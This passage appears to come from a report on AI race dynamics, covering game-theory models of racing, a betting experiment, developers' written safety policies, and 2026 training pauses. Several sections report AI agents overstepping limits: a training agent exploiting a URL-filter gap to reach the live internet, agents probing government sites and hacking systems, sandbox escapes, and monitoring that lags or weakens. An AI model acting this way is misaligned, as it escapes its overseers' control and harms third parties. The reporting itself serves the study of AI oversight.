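This stops when the leader reaches 0.2. To win, the other team would now have to go below 0.1, and winning would then be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the other team has no reason to go lower. If the leader became more careful, the other team, at 0.1, would overtake it. The chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader took every precaution and still won, its expected value would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the other team's from 0.1 to 0.5.

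If enmity is 1 instead, the same lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead Δ and the enmity *e*. The other team can win with a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore leaves the leader alone when

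*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It applies to any number of teams, because only the runner-up is close enough to threaten the leader. The teams' absolute skill doesn't affect the safety level, so two equally brilliant teams take as much risk as two equally mediocre ones.

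### More teams and more information

In the full model the teams' capabilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill usually decides the race, and a low one means that a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

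| What the teams know | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every case shown. When capabilities are public, this happens because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The average lead is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. The risk can fall, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks under these conditions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

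Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take more risk, but a team that knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind does. This complicates the case for developers being open about their progress, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The columns for lower enmity show that publishing every team's capability can even be safer than letting each team know only its own, because some rivals discover that they are too far apart to bother competing.

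These percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model assumes that precautions reduce speed one for one, that a single winner takes everything, and that somebody always builds the AI. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. If customers reward careful companies, as Brundage suggested, the model exaggerates the temptation to skip precautions. But it does show that the second premise can hold even when developers are neither reckless nor foolish. The teams in the model fear disaster and calculate correctly, yet they still end up with a level of risk that neither wants.

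### When safety research or a long lead does not help

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *To Regulate or Not* that the risk developers accept also depends on the length of the race. In their model, developers choose between safe and unsafe work each round, earning a little as they go and competing for a large prize at the end. If the end is near, developers who ignore safety win. This harms society only at some levels of risk, because faster progress also has benefits. If the end is far away, developers are, under some conditions, more cautious than is best for society, and strict safety rules would then make matters worse. That finding is more useful for ordinary product failures than for loss of control, which might leave no later rounds in which to recover.

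In the models so far, developers cannot delay using a system until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds this option. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster is worse for a state than losing the race.

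In this model, safety research makes each deployment less dangerous but also makes states more willing to deploy. In one example, where enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, they do so only when they are level. Above 20 percent, they hold those versions back until somebody has mastered the technology. Research that reduced the danger of each attempt from just over 20 percent to just under 17 percent would therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster.

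Below the lower threshold, both states are already taking the greatest risk available to them, so further safety research only helps. This point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states deploy even dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues conclude that scientists should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra deployment it encourages.

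They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether a long lead is safer. When enmity is high, a trailing state gambles if its technology gives it a real chance of winning, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, since it can match its old performance with a version it understands better. If it is very far behind, or minds losing less, it waits, and the danger grows as it approaches the leader. A rival is therefore most dangerous when it is behind but still has a real chance of winning. Lowering enmity never makes things worse in either model, but widening the lead, sharing information and improving safety each can in at least one of them.

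### An experiment on falling behind

Unlike the players in these models, people don't calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they play a similar game for money.

In the experiment, online participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's previous choices and progress. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The table shows what a player earned per round, in units worth two pence each.

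| Player's choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

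The rules strongly reward choosing Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game in the 90 percent group, against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once accepts a 10 percent chance of a setback to win the whole prize, and earns about 99 units on average.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. About 44 percent of these players were South African. The results supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, 56.4 and 55.8 percent of the time. Players' appetite for gambling, measured separately, didn't predict their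 choices either. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This was about a third of a standard deviation more than the other groups, a small to moderate difference.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If a player's rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose it next were roughly 2.4 times higher. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to keep choosing it.

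The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. Simpler analyses that ignored these combinations of previous choices showed no clear effect of position. All of these patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

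For the second premise, the experiment's main limitation is that every player had a rival. Without a comparison group playing alone, it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Much of the harm from a real disaster would fall on people other than the developers, which gives developers less reason to be careful than the players had. But developers also answer to boards, customers and courts, and they can talk to one another. The size of the effects is therefore unlikely to carry over to real developers. The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to, and it applies to safe choices as well as unsafe ones, since players whose rivals chose Safe were more likely to switch to Safe themselves.

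### Which game the race resembles

If developers copy one another, it matters a great deal whether mutual restraint would last once established. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look similar, but restraint would last in only one of them.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the following numbers to represent the view of people who favour racing. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

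| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

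These payoffs hold only if the winner keeps control of what it has built. Suppose instead that the winner has a 40 percent chance of losing control, and that losing control is as bad for both sides as being at the mercy of a rival, which has a payoff of 0. Racing alone is then worth 60 percent of 4, or 2.4, and racing together is worth 60 percent of 2, or 1.2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
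| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.4 |
| **A races** | 2.4, 0 | 1.2, 1.2 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. The outcome is stable if both hold back or if both race, but each prefers that both hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 25 percent, because racing alone is then worth less than 3.

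The threshold depends on how bad losing control is. If losing control is valued at −16 instead of 0, because extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, the threshold falls to 5 percent. Surveyed researchers typically estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 5 to 10 percent, so which of the two games applies may depend as much on this valuation as on the probability.

Holding back in a stag hunt still requires trusting rivals to do the same. With the payoffs in the second table, A should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. If the chance of losing control is 70 percent, A needs to be only 25 percent sure. The required confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If A has four, and each is 90 percent likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent. That is just under the two-thirds required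 by the second table, so A could trust each rival a good deal and still race.

Players in a stag hunt can all decline to build the system, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Racing to the Precipice* can only choose how carefully to build it. The paper mentions that coordination might let teams escape the outcome its formulas describe, but the formulas don't include this possibility.

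### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that for states the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over every other, including nuclear powers, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are true, a state that races faces three dangers in turn.

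The first risk is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to end up defenceless has a strong reason to attack the project's data centres before the project succeeds. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rival failed to see what was at stake, but such a rival wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to race against it. The state could try to keep the project secret, but that would be very hard given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If the rival can steal the research, the racing state loses its lead, but preventing the theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

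A project that avoids war could still lose control of its system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the belief in a decisive advantage makes it both more likely and worse. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would leave developers little time to adapt their methods of control. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its makers' own army.

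Finally, even a system that stayed under control would give a few people the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

Dangers of this kind don't automatically stop a state from racing. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US considers both outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead, since a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 percent chance. If it can lower its estimate of China's chance below 10 percent, it should hold back. Restraint is much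 easier to justify with their illustrative payoffs, which give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and give a lone racer 2 and its rival nothing. A state should then hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will, so even fairly unreliable ways of checking on the rival would be enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with more modest assumptions. They doubt that being first would bring a decisive advantage. A state might need to be many generations of AI ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing the weights or by sabotage. They also argue that racing undermines the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. Testing whether a system is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when it is. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with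 the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the first table accordingly. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense. But a side that races against a rival that holds back gets 3, the same as it would get by holding back, and it still does better by racing if the rival races. With these numbers, racing never does worse, so a side with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the value of racing alone falls below 3. Their argument that rapid development raises the chance that nobody stays in control is a good reason to lower it further, but their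 revised table applies the reduction for danger only when both sides race.

They rely more on the point that a rival's choice isn't fixed. A state that starts racing gives its rivals a reason to race too, so believing that a race exists can create one. They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI between states was under way, citing limited government investment, researchers moving freely between countries, and the number of leading models with open weights. But Fernández Domingos and Han note that several works describe recent AI development as a race, including a 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues that collected the judgements of 272 international experts. Both views can be true if companies are racing and governments aren't, or weren't yet in 2025.

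Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a country that starts a race may lose it. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and argue that the US would be foolish to provoke a contest it might not win. Their other two risks are war and loss of control. They expect war to become more likely, partly because AI is hard to count, unlike planes and missiles, which can be photographed from above. Two countries could sincerely disagree about whose AI is stronger, and each could enter a crisis expecting to win.

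Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who supports racing, argued in 2024 that the US should build a large lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety when the time came. Armstrong and colleagues' formula seems to support him, because the leader's safety level grows in proportion to its lead. But their model assumes that the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, and that its rival can neither steal its work nor attack it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not going to war to stop it, and on a US government that cares enough about alignment to slow down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests another problem, that a capable rival may respond to falling behind by taking more risks.

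### Players who doubt the danger

The case against racing persuades only people who believe in the danger. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, and considers that outcome no worse than being dominated, values racing alone at 90 percent of 4, or 3.6. That is more than the 3 they would get if both sides held back, so they still face a prisoner's dilemma.

One such player is enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose A puts the chance at 10 percent and B puts it at 40 percent. A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but B can see that A won't, so it races too, because racing gets it 1.2 and holding back gets it 0. B's greater worry doesn't change the outcome. This is a serious problem for the argument that racing is self-defeating, because experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than A's and B's.

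Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, and they think a shared awareness of the danger may be almost enough to keep an agreement in place. Rendall and colleagues are less optimistic about policymakers. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. This would make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to worry about losing control of it. Officials who take the danger seriously may gamble anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who warn that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind, just as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red.

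Restraint is easier if a second racer adds to the danger by making the first one hurry. In the second table, the chance of losing control is the same whether one side races or both do. If the chance is instead 30 percent with one racer and 60 percent with two, and losing control counts as −4, joining a rival's race is worth −1.6 and staying out is worth −1.2. A side that believed this would hold back even if it knew that its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because the dangers of racing could be worse than a rival's victory.

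It is less clear how well this applies to companies, because the arguments about decisive advantage and national survival concern states. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors, not national independence, so its enmity should be lower, and in the models it would take less risk. But there are more companies than superpowers, which makes trust harder to establish. A company also has reason to count only its own losses from a disaster, which cannot exceed everything it has, however much it harms others. Its managers might therefore see a 40 percent chance of catastrophe as a 40 percent chance of bankruptcy, a risk that some start-ups routinely accept.

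A power to block unsafe systems would change the payoffs even if nobody changed their mind about the danger. Suppose the sceptic, who values racing alone at 3.6, would get only 2 if it raced and was caught and stopped. If its rival is holding back, the sceptic should do so too once it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 37.5 percent. The power would not have to be certain to work, but the sceptic would have to believe that somebody was able and willing to use it.

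## Whether developers hold back on their own

If the third premise is right, and one unsafe system can be enough to cause loss of control whatever careful developers do, then a single developer can reduce the risk only partly by holding back. Suppose five frontier developers each run an independent 2 percent risk of a catastrophic deployment every year. Over ten years that makes 50 chances for such a deployment, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If one of the five becomes perfectly safe, 40 chances remain, and the ten-year risk is still about 55 percent.

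These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the yearly risk. They change a lot if the risks are linked or unevenly spread.

| How the risk is spread | Ten-year risk | Ten-year risk if one developer becomes perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers with independent risks of 2% a year | 64% | 55% |
| Five developers with one shared cause of failure, which has a 2% chance of striking each year | 18% | 18% |
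| One dominant developer at 2% a year, with rivals too far behind to cause a catastrophe | 18% | 0% if it is the dominant one |
| One careless developer at 8% a year and four careful ones at 0.5% | 64% | 18% if it is the careless one, 63% if it is a careful one |

A shared cause could be a training method that every developer uses and that turns out to produce deceptive models. The developers would then fail together, so treating their risks as independent overstates the total risk, but one developer's caution would make no difference. A dominant developer could remove the risk alone for as long as its lead lasted. The last row is the most discouraging because the developers most willing to hold back are probably the careful ones, whose restraint barely lowers the total risk.

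The table also assumes that rivals don't react. In the first row, suppose that customers and investors leave the developer that has become safe, and that competition for them raises the other four developers' yearly risk from 2 to 2.5 percent. The ten-year risk is then back at about 64 percent. If the other four copy the safe developer instead and cut their yearly risk to 1.5 percent, the ten-year risk falls to about 45 percent. Whether restraint is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how rivals respond, and developers have changed their written policies over this question.

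### What developers have promised in writing

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 added a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk.

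In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic predicted that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that careful developers would be less able to do safety research.

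OpenAI kept its main commitments but made them conditional. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, which would limit how much its own safeguards could help. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to it. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

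Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar condition. The February 2025 version says that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer applies them, and that Google DeepMind's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

The reasoning behind these exceptions is sound for misuse. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second system that might escape its makers' control adds to the chance of disaster. In the example of five developers, the fifth adds about eight percentage points to the ten-year risk, even though the other four are already taking the same risk.

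The exceptions also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival limits this effect, but safeguards slightly better than a careless rival's may still be inadequate. Each company also decides for itself whether it has met its conditions. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

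### Delayed and limited releases

Developers acted more cautiously in 2026 than these revisions might suggest. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model. It released a safer version in June, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

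Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its most capable model, though it has not said how much this cost. It also benefited, because the announcement advertised how capable the model was. The limited release didn't lead to a general slowdown, and most of the later delays were not voluntary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government had Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

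On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI's written policy seems to have influenced its response, since it required safeguards during development once a model might have reached the Critical level.

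The delay was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, though the exact length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had never given an earlier release date. The delay does not appear to have hurt demand. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power.

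### Pauses in training

OpenAI also slowed training in August, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. According to Fortune (2026), work on customer products also continued.

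OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave few figures. The clearest is that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total computing this covers. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a tiny amount for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. The lost time presumably cost more, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much.

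According to The Next Web, Anthropic at first argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its existing safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report. But about two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the decision to two incidents the company had reported in late July, including the one during the UK AI Security Institute's testing. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

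Two fierce rivals slowed down within weeks of each other, without any known agreement, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. This is evidence against the bleakest version of premise 4, in which a rival's pause is only a chance to get ahead. Nolan suggests that the companies had started competing to appear careful about safety. But each was responding to its own models' misbehaviour, so it isn't clear that either pause influenced the other.

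OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent doing web searches for a training task found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix. The pause ended on 1 October.

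日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of the timing. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run was not stopped for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This system wouldn't have helped much on 20 September if the delay came from people deciding what to do, but OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

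OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers: sandboxes, virtual machines that separate each job from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the computing cluster. The company uses its strongest models to attack these barriers. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the results, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

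OpenAI has not estimated what the September pause cost it. The pause did not cover the company's products, and OpenAI presented a range of new ones, including a personal assistant, at its annual developer conference on 29 September, while the pause was still in force. No rival is known to have paused alongside OpenAI.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. The pauses so far show that a frontier developer will stop expensive work when its own models misbehave. They are weaker evidence of what it would do in the harder case that premise 4 concerns, where nothing has gone wrong yet, the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and a pause could last a year. A company whose agents break into other people's systems also faces lawsuits and embarrassment, so it has selfish reasons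 to fix the problem quickly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

### What developers say they cannot do alone

Many people inside the companies agree with Adler. On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

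The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause but want the option of one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

Despite that headline, the signatories' position fits a stag hunt, in which each developer would stop if its rivals did, better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would keep racing anyway. The legal publication Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier did so verifiably. If that is sincere, developers mainly need trust and verification to slow down, and outside help could provide both. But a developer that secretly wanted to race would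 also have good reason to say this, because its rivals might slow down in response.

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were required. He thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. One of his reasons is that monitoring models' written reasoning, OpenAI's main way of checking whether its alignment methods work, is becoming less reliable as models improve.

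Pachocki also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He adds that he is not saying researchers collectively should greatly accelerate this work. This is close to a direct statement of premise 2 by someone under competitive pressure. He gives a separate argument for continuing quickly, which is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he warns against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness.

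Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety standards. He wants governments to turn company policies into widespread requirements for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Amodei (2026) set out a more detailed plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet, using a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weaker models of the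 time. They can learn far more from current models, he argued, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
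3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it will be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, without waiting for rivals. Amodei proposes the other two as collective measures, and notes that coordination would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". (In November he followed the essay with proposals for legislation.)

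The second step has a legal obstacle. Agreements between rivals to limit what they produce draw suspicion under US competition law, because cartels use them to raise prices. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. A coordinated pause is the hardest case, since the companies would jointly withhold their most valuable products. Altman told OpenAI staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but such a private agreement could expose all of them to legal action.

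### The White House accord

The government's response was much weaker than the developers had asked for. President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

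As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of checks at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
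- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

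None of the four layers limits how fast a company can increase its models' capabilities or gives an outsider the authority to stop it. The accord mostly commits companies to measures each could have taken alone. Its regular meetings could help build trust, and an outside auditor could supply some of the verification a later agreement would need. But the accord leaves the problem described in "Pacing the Frontier" largely unchanged.

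### Doubts about the developers' motives

Some critics think developers exaggerate how helpless they are. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, saying he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him as saying "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

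Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, although the two men's views of the danger seem close. They apparently disagree about whether a careful company reduces the danger by taking part. This is Karnofsky's deployment problem, and it gives sincere people a reason to continue at almost any level of risk if they believe their replacements would be worse. Every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can reason the same way, and Karnofsky noted that developers are biased towards seeing themselves as more careful.

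Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. If the evaluators earn far less than the engineers beside them, they will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company, and if the industry's funders match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the penalties for breaking the rules are severe.

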